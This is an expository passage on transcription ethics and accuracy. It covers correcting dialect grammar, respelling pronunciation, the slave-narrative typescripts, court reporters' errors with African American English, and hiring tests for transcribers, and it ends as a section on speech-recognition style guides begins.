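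An editor needs to know a dialect's grammar to tell a harmless correction from a harmful one. People who think of AAE as broken English are likely to misjudge corrections, because they look for a missing word instead of asking what the speaker's own word means.

### Arguments for and against

The argument from readability is strongest when readers do not know the dialect. "I don't know how nobody feel" is clear to anyone used to the construction, in which several negative words express one negation. A reader who learned at school that two negatives cancel out may stumble over it but would understand the corrected sentence at once. But much of what makes speech hard to read has nothing to do with dialect. Don Fry of the Poynter Institute, a school for journalists, gave Carvajal the example of his interview with Murray Kempton, a columnist known for elegant prose. Transcribed verbatim, both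 men's talk was full of "I mean" and "you know". Cleaning would have removed nearly all of that without changing anyone's grammar.

Limited space is a good reason to shorten JM's turn, but not to cut it in the middle of an argument. It is not a reason to standardise his grammar, since adding "are", "have" and "do" made his sentences longer.

A more serious reason to correct grammar is to spare speakers ridicule. In *It's patronising and discriminatory for academics to print respondents' inarticulacies*, Nelson criticises social researchers who interview working-class people respectfully and then print their words in the vernacular, which she thinks risks turning them into pantomime characters. Researchers correct their own prose before publishing it, but the people they interview usually don't get to correct their words. Bryant was similarly uneasy about Portis, conscious of the differences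 in class, background and race between the people who speak and those who write.

The first argument against correcting a speaker's grammar is that it removes evidence. A historian who wrote to the *Post* about Portis pointed out that his profession relies on newspapers as a first draft of history. Later readers cannot recover what Portis said from the corrected version. Linguists lose data in the same way, as do lawyers, who may need to know whether a witness described a habit or an event.

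Correction can also imply that the original was inadequate. The reporter who adds "are" to protect JM from readers who look down on AAE also accepts their opinion of it. This protection can harm other speakers too. If newspapers print capable people in standard English however they spoke, and keep dialect for colour, readers seldom see dialect used by someone they respect. David Finkel, a *Washington Post* writer, gave Carvajal an example of the expectations this can create. In a magazine article he had quoted a homeless Black woman and the white suburban woman who took her in. He had not cleaned up the Black woman's words, but some readers asked whether he had, because she sounded so good. Readers did not question the white woman's words.

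So one speaker's interests can conflict with those of speakers in general. JM might be better off if a particular reader saw standard English, while AAE speakers as a group might be better off if readers got used to seeing their grammar in print. Bucholtz recognises the conflict and does not recommend printing dialect everywhere, because she thinks newspaper readers are likely to misunderstand it without an explanation.

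Paraphrase avoids both problems. Craig Whitney, an assistant managing editor at the *New York Times*, told the *American Journalism Review* that paraphrase is preferable when a speaker uses dialect or bad grammar, unless the actual language is relevant to the story. The *Post*'s policy recommended the same for ungrammatical statements that would humiliate a speaker. Paraphrase misquotes nobody, but if a newspaper quotes speakers of standard English and paraphrases everybody else, its readers get only the first group's own words. An editor should therefore use paraphrase sparingly and for all kinds of speaker.

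### What speakers want

Editors who correct a quotation usually guess what the speaker would prefer, but a few researchers have asked. Corden and Sainsbury (2005), in *Research Participants' Views on Use of Verbatim Quotations*, interviewed 13 people in England about a project that helped them towards paid work through volunteering. They wrote a draft report that quoted everyone, sent it out on paper or tape, and then discussed it with the 11 people they could still reach.

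Some people wanted the researchers to tidy everything, removing "you know" and replacing "wanna", because they thought a report should be grammatical and speakers should come across as reasonable and intelligent. Some of them also thought that regional expressions could lead readers to judge a speaker badly. Others said that there was no point in using people's own words if the researchers altered them, and that the result would be "untrue". After hearing the reasons for editing, several of those who had opposed it agreed that a strong accent might be too hard to read on paper. People still disagreed about impaired speech. Some who had relatives who stammered did not want the repetitions shown, while one person insisted that a speaker would notice the change and might resent it.

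When asked about speech that might identify someone as belonging to a minority, participants from minority ethnic backgrounds favoured editing it or asking the speaker. One participant asked the researchers to change punctuation and tense and to remove phrases such as "like I said", and they did. The researchers also changed "cos" to "because" throughout. They had worried that it might be hard to meet everyone's requests, but most were fairly quick and easy.

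Highly educated people can be just as uncomfortable about their own speech. Mero-Jaffe (2011), in *Is that what I said?*, sent transcripts to 16 women she had interviewed about a school testing project in Israel, among them professors, head teachers and policymakers. She had already removed the stutters, pauses and grammatical errors, partly to avoid insulting the women. Five replied, and all five corrected the language further. One asked, "Is that what I sound like?" Their embarrassment came from judging talk by the standards of writing, which hardly anyone's talk meets, and had little to do with dialect.

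These results support Nelson's worry about embarrassment, but they come from small groups, and the 11 women who did not answer may have been content, busy or too uncomfortable to reply. Neither study asked AAE speakers how they wanted their grammar to appear. The closest evidence is two stories that Fry told Carvajal. A reporter at the *St. Petersburg Times* in Florida wanted to show that a Black athlete could move easily between standard English and dialect, and asked whether he minded appearing in both. He did not mind, but many readers did. In Alaska, Native people complained to a local newspaper's editorial board that the paper had rewritten their spare way of speaking as standard English. The editors had presumably thought, like Ferguson, that they were doing their sources a favour.

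### Testing a correction

A transcriber has to judge each change separately, because neither always correcting grammar nor never correcting it suits every speaker and purpose. Four questions address most of the problems in the cases above.

If correcting a speaker's grammar might change the meaning, the transcriber should keep the speaker's words and add an explanation in brackets if readers need one: "She be leaving [regularly leaves] the door unlocked." A transcriber who does not know the dialect well enough to judge should ask someone who does. Nobody should put "[sic]" after a habitual *be*, because that would label correct AAE as a mistake. Under DBF's *Sentence Structure*, transcribers put "[sic]" after a slip such as "subscription" for "prescription", whoever the speaker is.

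Whether a transcriber corrects grammar or preserves it as evidence, the same choice should apply to every speaker, including the judge. This can't be checked by looking only at the null copula (leaving out "are", for example), because only some speakers use it. The comparison has to cover all departures from written standard English, such as a judge's "between you and I" or a lawyer's unfinished sentence.

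The newspaper could have told readers, in one line above the panel discussion, that it had shortened the speakers' remarks and edited their grammar. Skukauskaite (2012), in *Transparency in Transcribing*, argues that many interview studies also treat transcripts as verbatim and rarely explain the decisions behind them. One of her examples is her own early transcript of a Lithuanian teacher's interview, which she wrote straight into English sentences. Disclosure is not enough where the exact words matter, as they do in court or in a reference transcript for a speech recogniser, because readers who know that the grammar was changed still cannot tell what it was before.

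The surest way to find out whether a speaker would accept a correction is to ask, as the reporter in Florida did, and to show the person both versions. The request should be about grammar only. Mero-Jaffe's interviewees also wanted to delete gossip and passages that might offend colleagues, and she cites Hagens and colleagues (2009), who found that sending transcripts back added little accuracy and lost some valuable material. When a speaker wants corrections but the original words are evidence, the transcriber can keep a verbatim version on file and mention it in the corrected version they publish.

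## Deciding how to spell a speaker's pronunciation

After settling a speaker's words and grammar, a transcriber still has to decide how to spell the pronunciation. English spelling records pronunciation loosely, so different ways of saying "going to" look the same in print. JM, the panellist on the Los Angeles programme, said "gonna" in "it's going to be here for a while" and the AAE form "gon", a single long syllable, in "folks ain't going to forget this". The newspaper printed "going to" both times. Bucholtz thinks that was reasonable, because the details of his pronunciation did not matter for the newspaper's purposes.

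### Four ways to spell one phrase

| Method | JM's phrase | What a reader learns about his pronunciation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard spelling | It's going to be here for a while | Nothing |
| Colloquial spelling | It's gonna be here for a while | He ran "going to" together, as many people do |
| Eye dialect | It's going to bee heer for uh while | Nothing, though the page looks as if he had an accent |
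| Phonetic alphabet | It's going to [gʌnə] be here for a while | The sounds he used in "going to" |

Colloquial spelling shows the shortenings of ordinary connected speech. Eye dialect respells words without showing a different pronunciation, as in "heer" for "here". The International Phonetic Alphabet gives each sound its own symbol. Here ʌ is the vowel in "cup" and ə is the weak vowel at the end of "sofa". The eye dialect version is invented. The version with phonetic symbols follows Bucholtz's transcript, which keeps the standard words and adds symbols only where the pronunciation interested her.

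The term "eye dialect" is more useful when limited to odd spellings that record no difference in sound, though many people use it for any odd spelling that suggests an accent. A transcriber can defend "dat" for "that" as information because it records a real difference in sound, but can't defend "wuz" for "was" on those grounds, since most Americans pronounce the word that way.

### Respelling in scholarly transcripts

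Transcribers who respell usually mean well. Conversation analysts, who study how people organise their talk, often respell on principle. Jim Schenkein, who edited a collection of their work in 1978, wanted a transcript "that will look to the eye how it sounds to the ear". Bucholtz approves of this concern for the reader but doubts that spelling can reflect speech so directly. She collected examples from ten widely read texts in discourse analysis, the study of language in use.

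The spellings were inconsistent even within one transcriber's work, where "emergency" appeared alongside "emergensee" and "because" alongside "b'cuz". Bucholtz did not have the recordings, but "emergency" and "emergensee" are hard to read as two different pronunciations. "Wron'" for "wrong" matches no likely pronunciation. It seems to copy the dropped "g" of "workin'", but speakers make that change only in the ending "-ing". "Enuf" would be informative only if other people still pronounced the "gh" in "enough".

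Bucholtz (2007), in *Variation in transcription*, later proposed treating such differences as variation to be understood, while other critics saw them as errors to remove. This approach suits researchers who study transcribers, but a reader who sees "emergensee" in a transcript cannot tell that the spelling reflects the transcriber more than the speaker.

Scholars also respelled pronunciations that differed from their own. The pronunciations spelled "stoopid", "avenoo" and "dudn't" (for "doesn't") are ordinary in the American Midwest, where people do not regard them as non-standard. Bucholtz talks that way herself and suspects that most transcribers would be unwilling to print their own speech in such spellings.

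In one of the ten texts, the spelling followed the researcher's opinion of the speakers. The researcher contrasted a "more effective" speaker with a "less effective" one, and printed "workin'" and "me 'n' this girl" for the second speaker only. The first speaker's words appeared as "and how I would go about solving it". Bucholtz allows that this speaker may have pronounced the "g" in "solving", because the talk was fairly formal. But people regularly shorten "and" even in careful speech, and the transcript showed this only for the second speaker.

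The clearest harm was to Stan, the man with an intellectual disability. Alan Ryave, who published the transcript in 1978, argued that Stan's mental abilities were irrelevant to how the conversation worked. But Stan's line about holding on to a boat begins "Wih A one Boat yuh" and gets harder to read. Preston had to guess at its meaning, and Bucholtz found that the context did not help. In standard spelling, Preston's reading is practical advice that anyone might give. Because Ryave kept far more of Stan's sounds than a newspaper would have, readers cannot understand most of what Stan said.

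### How readers judge respelled speech

In 1985 Preston tested whether respelling a speaker's words lowers readers' opinion of that speaker. He invented a conversation and gave people a transcript that used only standard spellings for some speakers and some non-standard spellings for others. According to Nguyen's summary in *Transcription as Methodology* (2005), any non-standard spelling lowered readers' estimates of a speaker's social class. Because the conversation was invented, readers can't have been responding to a real accent.

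In *The voices people read*, Jaffe and Walton (2000) borrowed from the matched-guise test, in which people rate the same speaker in two varieties without realising it is one person. Participants evaluated the people they imagined behind texts in non-standard spelling, gave interviews about language, and read texts aloud in both standard and non-standard spelling. They took non-standard spelling as a sign of low socioeconomic status, spontaneously and without questioning it. Their reading voices also changed markedly between the two kinds of text, so they were giving the imagined speakers an accent as well as a social class.

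Bucholtz found that readers judged speakers this way even when all the respellings were eye dialect, and even when they knew that the text was a transcript. Eye dialect carries no information about accent, so the low status came from the spelling alone. The study relies on interviews and close analysis of individual readers, so it is better evidence that people make this inference than of how often they make it. Neither experiment shows the consequences, such as whether a juror would believe a witness less if the transcript respelled their speech.

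Respelling may make a speaker seem unsophisticated even when the pronunciation is prestigious. In *accusative cursing*, a thread on a linguists' mailing list, James Harbeck pointed out that many upper-class British people say "et" for "ate", but that "et" in print makes readers think of a country hick. After members had traded examples, Preston (2007) reminded them about his experiment.

Nguyen tested whether transcribers' opinions affect their spelling. She asked 28 first-year students at the University of Michigan, none with a background in linguistics, to transcribe short recordings of four women. One spoke Southern Appalachian English, one AAE, one an unstigmatized variety of American English, and one British English. Nguyen asked the students to write word for word and to give a reader the same impression a listener would get, but let them spell however they liked. Afterwards, the students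 rated each speaker.

The students respelled the Appalachian woman's speech most, at about six percentage points above their own average, and the other three speakers' speech less than average. They also rated her the least educated, at 2.9 on a five-point scale on which 3 meant trade school or community college, but all four speakers were final-year undergraduates, doctoral students or lecturers. Across the recordings, students respelled more when they rated a speaker as less educated or less like themselves.

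Students respelled the AAE speaker's words less than average and thought her better educated than the woman with the unstigmatised American accent, which simple prejudice against dialects would not explain. But the study used only one speaker for each variety, so it can't separate attitudes to a dialect from attitudes to the individual speaker.

Nguyen's best evidence comes from comparing how students transcribed the same women on two topics. Each woman spoke once about the wedding dress she would choose and once about the kind of teacher she would like to be. Students respelled the wedding recordings more, and rated the women nearly a point lower for education when they talked about dresses. Nguyen concludes that transcribers' spelling depends on the prestige they give the speaker, and not only on familiar ways of writing an accent. The two recordings contained different words, though, and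 transcribers may respell some words more readily than others. The students were also told to convey an impression, which probably encouraged respelling, so professional transcribers may do less of it.

### Preston, Fine and the case for dialect spelling

Preston had proposed in 1982 that folklorists transcribe words and grammatical endings accurately, and show pronunciation only when it matters to the folklore or to clarity. Under this rule, a transcriber would keep JM's "ain't" and null copula, but write his "gon" as "going to" unless the pronunciation matters. Preston objected to other respellings because their main effect on readers was "a demotion of opinion of the speaker represented".

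The folklorist Elizabeth Fine replied in 1983 with *In Defense of Literary Dialect*, which defended the kind of respelling that novelists use. She thought that phonetic symbols were too hard for readers, and that Preston's rule was too hard for folklorists, who would need sociolinguistic theory to apply it. She also argued that folklore is an artistic performance, so a text that omits the teller's manner of speaking leaves out part of the art. And if transcribers keep only the details that matter to their own research, later researchers lose the rest.

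Bucholtz has little patience with the complaint about difficulty, since it rejects the tools of linguistics as too much bother. For a book of folktales aimed at the public, though, Fine is surely right that few people will read phonetic symbols. Bucholtz takes the loss of detail more seriously, and it matters to anyone working from a transcript without the recording. But literary dialect preserves detail badly. A later researcher who finds "b'cuz" and "because" on the same page cannot tell whether the speaker pronounced the word in two ways. This is because, as Balhorn explains in *Paper Representations of the Non-Standard Voice*, dialect spelling in literature gets its meaning from its contrast with standard written English, and linguistic accuracy is not its main purpose. Fine's point about lost detail is therefore a reason to keep the recording or make a phonetic transcript, but it gives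 little support to literary dialect.

Fine's point about performance is harder to answer. If a storyteller gives the fox a smooth voice and the bear a slow drawl, a transcript in standard spelling loses the joke. Preston's rule allows for this, because the pronunciation matters to the folklore. He and Fine disagree mainly about what a transcriber should do with all the other sentences, and on that question the evidence about readers favours Preston.

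Preston (2000) softened his position a little in *Mowr and mowr bayud spellin'*. He still held that respelling inevitably lowers estimates of a speaker's status and intelligence, but accepted that variation in spelling also reflects social practices and does not always express the same attitude. Speakers in a transcript, unlike someone who types "wuz" to a friend, have not chosen how they come across.

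### The Federal Writers' Project

The largest dispute over dialect spelling took place inside the United States government. Between 1936 and 1938 the Federal Writers' Project, which employed out-of-work writers during the Depression, interviewed more than 2,000 former slaves. The accounts survive as typescripts, so readers can't compare the spellings with the speakers' voices, as scholars could with the disc recordings.

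The correspondence in the Federal Writers' Project's *Slave Narratives* (1941) shows editors in Washington trying to control the spelling. On 14 April 1937 they sent state offices a list of spellings to avoid, including "wuz" for "was" and "daid" for "dead". John Lomax, the project's adviser on folklore, had written the list. He wanted simpler dialect, and recommended forms such as "po'" for "poor". Eight days later, in formal instructions, he told interviewers to write a person's words down as nearly as possible as spoken, but without spelling "so complicated that it may confuse the reader". The account of a Georgia woman, Lula Flannigan, was attached as "an excellent method of reporting an interview", although it used spellings from the list. It opens "Dey says I wuz jes fo' years ole when de war wuz over", and later uses "daid".

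In June the states received notes by Sterling Brown, a Black poet and professor at Howard University who was the project's editor on Negro affairs. Brown wanted "truth to idiom" to come first and "exact truth to pronunciation" second. He thought that misspellings and apostrophes repelled readers, but that the speakers' phrases, such as "piddled in de fields", were worth keeping. He listed 21 spellings to drop, including "wuz", "waggin" and "ole", and asked for a single spelling of words such as "patrollers", which interviewers were spelling in at least three ways. "Ret" was probably as accurate a spelling of "right" as "raght", but a reader who met both would be puzzled.

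The Library of Congress's *A Note on the Language of the Narratives* credits Lomax with the sentence about idiom, although the project's own list of files names Brown as the person who prepared the notes. It also identifies a weakness in Brown's instruction that interviewers record any pronunciation notably different from "the usual", which assumed that everyone agreed on what was usual. Most interviewers were white, none had professional training in phonetic transcription, and they had grown up with a long tradition of printed caricatures of Black speech.

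The historian Catherine Stewart read the correspondence between the state and federal offices. Slate's *Is the Greatest Collection of Slave Narratives Tainted by Racism?* (2016) reports that she found white Southern directors inventing racial explanations, such as ingrained laziness, for how former slaves spoke, though some of the features were common in Southern speech generally. Black interviewers rarely used dialect spelling. One of them, Rachel Austin, introduced the centenarian Luke Towns as a man known for his memory who had often recited Shakespeare in public.

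Heavy dialect spelling in these typescripts is not proof of careful listening. Library of Congress' *The Limitations of the Slave Narrative Collection* questions how accurately interviewers took down people's words, especially where they gave dialect great attention. Several versions of some Mississippi interviews survive, and Facing South's *Oral History of Slavery* notes dialect changes in the later ones. An editor who adds dialect to a finished draft is probably working from an idea of how such a person talks. A study of the same archive, *‘Lawdy! I was sho’ happy when I was a slave!’* (2014), describes heavy-handed editing at both state and federal level before publication.

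Standard spelling did not guarantee faithful wording either. Brown had noticed that interviewers attributed their own prose to former slaves, such as "inflicting wounds from which he never fully recovered". In his notes, he asked for the speaker's own words, in spelling that did not distract from them.

### What the phonetic alphabet solves and what it costs

Phonetic symbols avoid the main faults of respelling because they do not look like mistakes and mean the same thing whatever the reader's accent. Gail Jefferson, a founder of conversation analysis, heard seven pronunciations of "of" on a set of tapes and wrote them as "of", "uff", "ohv", "awv", "off", "awf" and "aff". As Bucholtz points out, many Americans from the Midwest and West would pronounce "off" and "awf" the same way. Another scholar, Candace West, explained her spelling "sez" as rhyming with "fez", though one phonetic symbol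 would have been enough.

Respelling can also confuse pronunciation with grammar. "She sez we can go" looks non-standard, although its grammar and the pronunciation it represents are both standard. "She say we can go" contains only dictionary spellings, but its grammar is non-standard. A transcriber who writes "She says [sɛz]" keeps the two apart by showing grammar in ordinary spelling and pronunciation in phonetic symbols.

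The main drawback of phonetic symbols is that they put off readers without linguistic training, as linguists whose work crosses disciplines complain. Bucholtz thinks these readers have a reasonable objection to a highly technical text. She argues that respelling risks making speakers look ignorant, so that readers feel superior to the transcript, while phonetic symbols risk making speakers look technical, so that readers feel inferior to it. The phonetic alphabet is also not culturally neutral, since it builds on Roman letters and European spelling habits. Its accuracy in a transcript is limited by how well the transcriber hears the speech.

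### Choosing by reader and purpose

The safest starting point is to use standard spelling but keep the speaker's own words and grammar. A transcriber should use a nonstandard spelling only where the pronunciation matters to the people who will use the transcript.

| Who will read it, and why | Spelling |
|---|---|
| Newspaper readers or jurors who need to know what somebody said | Standard throughout |
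| A court in a dispute over one sound, such as "pass" or "passed" | Standard, with phonetic symbols and a plain explanation for that word, and its time on the recording |
| Linguists studying a pronunciation | Phonetic symbols for that feature, standard elsewhere |
| The general public, reading a folktale or a book about accents | Standard, with a few explained respellings where the sound is part of the performance |

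The last row follows Bucholtz, who accepts non-standard spelling as a substitute for phonetic symbols when the audience can't read them. Eye dialect is not appropriate in any row. Where a dialect word has no standard spelling, the transcriber should use one form throughout, as Brown wanted for "patrollers".

Writing "gonna" is acceptable if the transcriber does so for everyone who says it, but even consistent spelling may affect some speakers more than others. *Entextualization, mediatization and authentication* examines transcripts from two broadcasting projects about dialect, the BBC's *Voices* and the American series *Do You Speak American?* Both experts and ordinary people appeared in non-standard spelling, but the transcripts associated it more closely with dialect speakers, which made them look authentic but less authoritative. When in doubt, a transcriber should therefore write "going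 to" for everybody. Before writing "workin'" for an interviewee, a transcriber should check whether the interviewer also drops the "g" on the same recording.

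## Choosing and testing the people who transcribe

Rules about grammar and spelling help only if the transcriber understood the speaker. People who don't know a dialect can mishear it without noticing, because what they write down makes sense to them. The best evidence comes from court reporters, who must be certified as accurate to work.

### The Philadelphia experiment

Pennsylvania requires its court reporters to be certified at 95% accuracy or better. In *Testifying While Black* (2019), Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues tested how close 27 Philadelphia court reporters, about a third of the official pool, came to that figure with African American English (AAE).

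Jones and Kalbfeld describe the method in a blog post, *Testifying While Black*, which shares the paper's title. Nine native speakers of AAE from Philadelphia, Harlem and Jersey City each read 83 sentences aloud. The sentences came from real speech and covered 13 features of the dialect, singly and in combination. For each sentence, the reporters heard a warning tone, the sentence twice, and then ten seconds of silence. They had to transcribe it and paraphrase it in "classroom English". They said that the sound was better than they were used to in court and that they had more than enough time.

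| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Words right, on average | 82.9% |
| Words right, best and worst reporter | 91.2% and 58.4% |
| Sentences entirely right, on average | 59.5% |
| Sentences entirely right, best and worst reporter | 77% and 18% |
| Transcriptions that changed the who, what, when or where | 701 of 2,241 (31%) |
| Sentences paraphrased correctly | 33% |

The legal journalist Accurso gives the range for words and the count of 701 in *Court Reporters Likely Fail to Accurately Transcribe Testimony*. The range for sentences appears in *Dialectal Due Process* (2023), a note by L. Alexander Walker III, then a Harvard law student. (Anne Graffam Walker, who studied how court reporters deliberately correct grammar, is a different person.) Jones and Kalbfeld give conflicting figures for the paraphrases, writing in one place that reporters failed 77% of the time and in another that they succeeded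 with 33% of sentences. The 33% figure is almost certainly right, since the linguists King and Rickford (2023) also give it in *Language on Trial*.

The certified reporters made about 17 mistakes in every hundred words, and certification allows five. This is a fairer comparison than the finding that news reports led with, that the reporters got two sentences in five wrong. Certification is scored by word, and counting sentences makes the shortfall look larger because one wrong word makes a whole sentence wrong. The published examples average about six words, and a reporter who got 95% of words right, with the mistakes scattered at random, would get only about 74% of six-word sentences entirely right (0.95⁶).

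The reporters' mistakes seem to have come in clumps. They got 82.9% of words right, and if their mistakes had been scattered at random, they would have got only about a third of six-word sentences entirely right. They got 59.5%, so they must have taken down many sentences perfectly and missed much of others.

### What the reporters missed

| The speaker said | Meaning | A reporter wrote |
|---|---|---|
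| "He don't be in that neighborhood" | He isn't usually in that neighborhood | "We going to be in this neighborhood" |
| "That cop partner been got transferred" | That cop's partner was transferred a long time ago | "That cop partner, Ben, got transferred" |
| "He a delivery man" | He is a delivery man | "He's Larry, man" |

The first sentence contains habitual *be* in the negative. AAE speakers often drop the first and last consonants of "don't", so it sounds close to "gon", the form of "going to" that JM used on the radio panel. Walker (2025), in *Black English for Lawyers*, a guide to the dialect, notes that the Philadelphia reporters were especially prone to confuse the two. A witness who said that a man did not usually go to a neighborhood would be recorded as saying that they themselves planned to go there.

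The second contains stressed "been", which puts an event far in the past or, for a state, means that it began long ago and still continues. Alger (2021), in *More Than What Meets the Ear*, gives the example "She been married", which means that the woman married long ago and is still married, though many outsiders would assume the marriage was over. The Philadelphia reporter mistook the stressed word for a name, so the transcript included a person called Ben and omitted the information about time.

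In the third example, the speaker used a null copula, leaving out a form of "be". The reporter wrote "He's" and changed the remaining words to fit, then paraphrased the sentence as "He's a leery man". Other reporters misunderstood a phrase containing the N-word that AAE speakers can use to mean "I". One wrote "He got home", which turned a statement about the speaker into one about somebody else.

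According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Are Philly court reporters accurate with black dialect?*, the researchers classed 11% of the transcriptions as gibberish, such as "He's bindling me" for "He don't eat meat". Gibberish is less dangerous than a plausible-looking error like "Ben, got transferred", because a lawyer who reads gibberish will suspect a mistake.

Transcribers make the same kind of mistake in real cases. King and Rickford cite a jail call from East Palo Alto, California, in which a man said "I'm fitna be admitted", meaning that he was about to be admitted. The police transcript has "I'm fit to be admitted". In the same call he said "He come tell (me) bout I'm gonna take the TV", reporting what another man had told him. The police wrote three question marks followed by "I'm gonna take the TV", so he seems to be saying that he will steal the TV himself.

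### Comparing AAE with standard English

Neither the paper's abstract nor Jones and Kalbfeld's account includes a score for standard English sentences played under the same conditions, so the size of the dialect effect is uncertain. Court reporters might have fallen short of 95% on standard English too, because disconnected sentences from strangers are harder to follow than testimony, in which each answer helps the listener with the next. Many of the errors occurred exactly where the grammar or pronunciation of AAE differs from standard English, which points to dialect as a cause, but it is unclear how many of the 17 mistakes per hundred words would have happened anyway.

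American courts and lawyers often send recordings to private transcription firms, whose accuracy hardly anyone outside the firms has checked. In *Evidence and Assessing Verbatim Transcription Quality of Black English*, Alexander Walker (2026) tested human and AI transcription on Black English and on standard American English. Both the human and the AI transcripts had more mistakes for Black English, and the mistakes often changed or obscured the meaning in ways that could matter legally.

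Walker had described a plan for such a study in the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *Student Fellow Project*. Native speakers of each dialect would read the same content aloud, and the recordings would go to transcription firms. This is the right design because any difference in errors must then come from the way people spoke or from the individual readers. In the chapter's abstract, Walker gives the direction of the difference but doesn't give its size or say whether people or software did better. So the 2026 study is better evidence that a gap exists, while the 2019 study gives more detail about what goes wrong.

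How far either result generalizes is debatable. Nandgaonkar (2021), replying to Alger, doubted that results from one city apply to courts across the United States. The exact percentages probably don't apply elsewhere, because AAE varies by region and courts hire differently. But the same type of error does occur elsewhere. In a case in central Australia, a speaker of Aboriginal English called a man "properly his father", meaning his real father, and the court reporter wrote "probably his father".

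### What a certificate measures

According to Jones and Kalbfeld, certification exams test speed, accuracy and technical vocabulary, mostly on the speech of lawyers and judges. *Dialectal Due Process* describes the exam for certified realtime reporters, which federal courts recognise. Candidates transcribe five minutes of testimony at 200 words a minute and must get 96% right, which allows 40 mistakes in 1,000 words. The National Court Reporters Association accepts dialect as a topic for continuing education but has no standard course or test on it.

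A reporter can meet such a standard every working day and still fail one group of speakers. Suppose that lawyers and the judge speak 90% of the words in a hearing, and the reporter gets 98% of those right. A witness who speaks AAE supplies the other 10%, and the reporter gets 82.9% of those right, the Philadelphia average:

0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 82.9% = 96.5%

The transcript passes even though one in six of the witness's words is wrong, and those may be the most important words in a criminal trial.

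A transcript can have every word right and still obscure what the speaker meant. In 2015 Warren Demesme, under questioning by New Orleans police, told them to "give me a lawyer dog". They did not, and he confessed. He was using "dog" as a form of address, like "man", but the prosecution's transcript had no comma before it. When the Louisiana Supreme Court turned down his appeal in 2017, one justice wrote that a reference to a "lawyer dog" was too ambiguous to count as a request for counsel. The comma might not have changed the outcome, since his request began with "if" and the justice relied on an earlier ruling about tentative requests. But a transcriber who knew the dialect would have included it, and a test of word accuracy would not detect that it was missing.

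### Weighing the remedies

Jones and colleagues want certifying bodies to test reporters on the dialects they are most likely to encounter, as well as on standard English. The bodies would need only recordings and reliable transcripts of them. Walker points out that there is no standard test of proficiency in Black English, but certification would test whether candidates can write down what a speaker said, not whether they can speak the dialect. Unlike the other remedies, testing can keep a poor transcriber out of the job even if nobody knows how to train a better one.

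Court reporters themselves seem to want training, and all of those in the experiment said they would like to improve. Jones helped a company called CulturePoint build a course on the grammar and accents of non-standard dialects, but Jones and Kalbfeld give no results for it. More experienced reporters were not significantly more accurate, although the reporters said they regularly heard voices like those in the experiment, especially in criminal court. Exposure alone doesn't seem to teach the dialect, perhaps because nobody tells reporters when they have misheard. But one white reporter understood stressed "been" every time, so an outsider can learn at least that feature.

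A course should teach the dialect itself. Alger also recommends training in implicit language bias, but *Dialectal Due Process* cites research that gives little reason to think such training changes behaviour. Attitudes do matter. Several reporters wished the speakers spoke "better" English, and so blamed them for the reporters' own failure to understand. But a reporter who thinks well of AAE will still write "Ben" for stressed "been" if they have never heard of it.

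The evidence for recruiting people who speak the dialect is mixed. The seven or so Black reporters in Philadelphia transcribed no more accurately than the others, though they were better at paraphrasing. Jones and Kalbfeld suspect that neighborhood and attitudes to the dialect explain this, as Black reporters often stressed that they did not talk that way. The researchers also tested seven lawyers, three of whom spoke AAE, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the Black lawyers scored much higher than the rest. Both groups are too small to settle the matter. The two results are compatible if knowing the dialect helps, because many Black Americans do not speak AAE and race is therefore a poor guide to who knows it. An employer should recruit from the communities concerned but choose people by how well they transcribe. The same caution applies to customers who label recordings as African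 American speech when ordering transcripts from a commercial firm such as Rev.

The most drastic proposal is to provide interpreters. In 2010 the Drug Enforcement Administration advertised for nine translators of "Ebonics", another name for AAE, and several prominent linguists thought the idea had merit. Jones, Kalbfeld and their 2019 co-authors oppose translators for AAE speakers. Kalbfeld thinks people whose dialect has existed in the United States for centuries can reasonably expect a court to understand them. Interpreters are also expensive, at $495 a day in federal courts when Walker was writing in 2023, and a native speaker of English may feel insulted by the offer of one. A record containing only the interpreter's standard English would also lose the witness's own words.

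An interpreter could help more by checking a transcript against the recording. King and Rickford describe a British police interview in which a speaker of Jamaican Creole said that on hearing shots he "drap a groun" (fell to the ground). The transcriber wrote "I drop the gun". An interpreter who knew Jamaican Creole compared the transcript with the recording and corrected the error, which had made the man appear to say he had been holding a gun. One case isn't enough to judge how often such checks succeed.

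Reporters could also ask speakers to repeat themselves. Under Philadelphia's rules they should do so when in doubt, but many told the researchers that they felt discouraged from interrupting. Interrupting can harm the witness. Rachel Jeantel, a friend of Trayvon Martin, the teenager George Zimmerman killed, testified in AAE at Zimmerman's trial in 2013. When the court reporter queried her phrase "second later", she repeated it as "a couple second later", so the question altered her testimony slightly. Jurors had trouble following her too, and one later said that she was not credible. Requests for clarification also catch only the errors that reporters suspect, and the person who wrote "He's Larry, man" had no reason to suspect one.

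### A test to run before hiring

A court or a team collecting speech data can test in an afternoon how well a candidate transcribes the speakers the job involves. Preparing the test takes longer, but the organisation can reuse the material.

1. Collect about 1,000 words of recorded speech in the dialect and 1,000 in standard English, from several speakers of each. Match the two sets for topic, speed and sound quality, and use the kind of recording that the job involves.
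2. Make a reference transcript of each set, using the procedure for disputed recordings and, for the dialect set, listeners who all know the dialect. In each set, mark 40 places where a mistake would change who did something, what they did, when or where.
3. Give every candidate the same instructions: keep the speaker's grammar, and mark any passage that you are unsure of. Allow replays only if the job does.
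4. Score the two sets separately, both for words and for the 40 marked places. Count passages that the candidate marked as doubtful apart from confident mistakes, since somebody can go back and check them.

The employer should apply its usual standard, such as 95% of words, to each set separately, not to their average. A candidate who does badly on both has a general problem with accuracy, while one who does well only on standard English has a problem with the dialect. The Philadelphia experiment could not show which problem a transcriber had.

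The marked places are enough to identify weak candidates but not to rank good ones. Someone who would get 60% of such places right on average will usually score between 18 and 30 out of 40, while someone who would get 90% right will usually score between 32 and 40. Two candidates who score 35 and 38 may be equally good. If the employer trains the people it hires, it should then test them again on fresh recordings from the same speakers, alongside some colleagues who have not yet been trained. Both groups may improve simply because they have taken the test before, so only the trained group's extra improvement is evidence that the training worked.

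## Writing the transcription rules for speech recognition data

A transcriber who understands the speaker still has to decide whether to write "um", "gonna" or "he a delivery man". This decision affects one case in a court record, but it can affect everyone who later talks to a speech recogniser trained on the transcripts. Companies and research teams therefore give their transcribers a style guide, which sets rules for what to write down.

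### How a rule becomes a habit

Speech recognisers learn the rules their transcribers followed, even when those rules contradict each other. Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026) showed this in *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* by further training copies of OpenAI's recogniser Whisper on English recordings. Some recordings had verbatim transcripts, which kept fillers, repetitions and cut-off words, and the rest had cleaned ones. The researchers varied the verbatim share from 0% to 100%.

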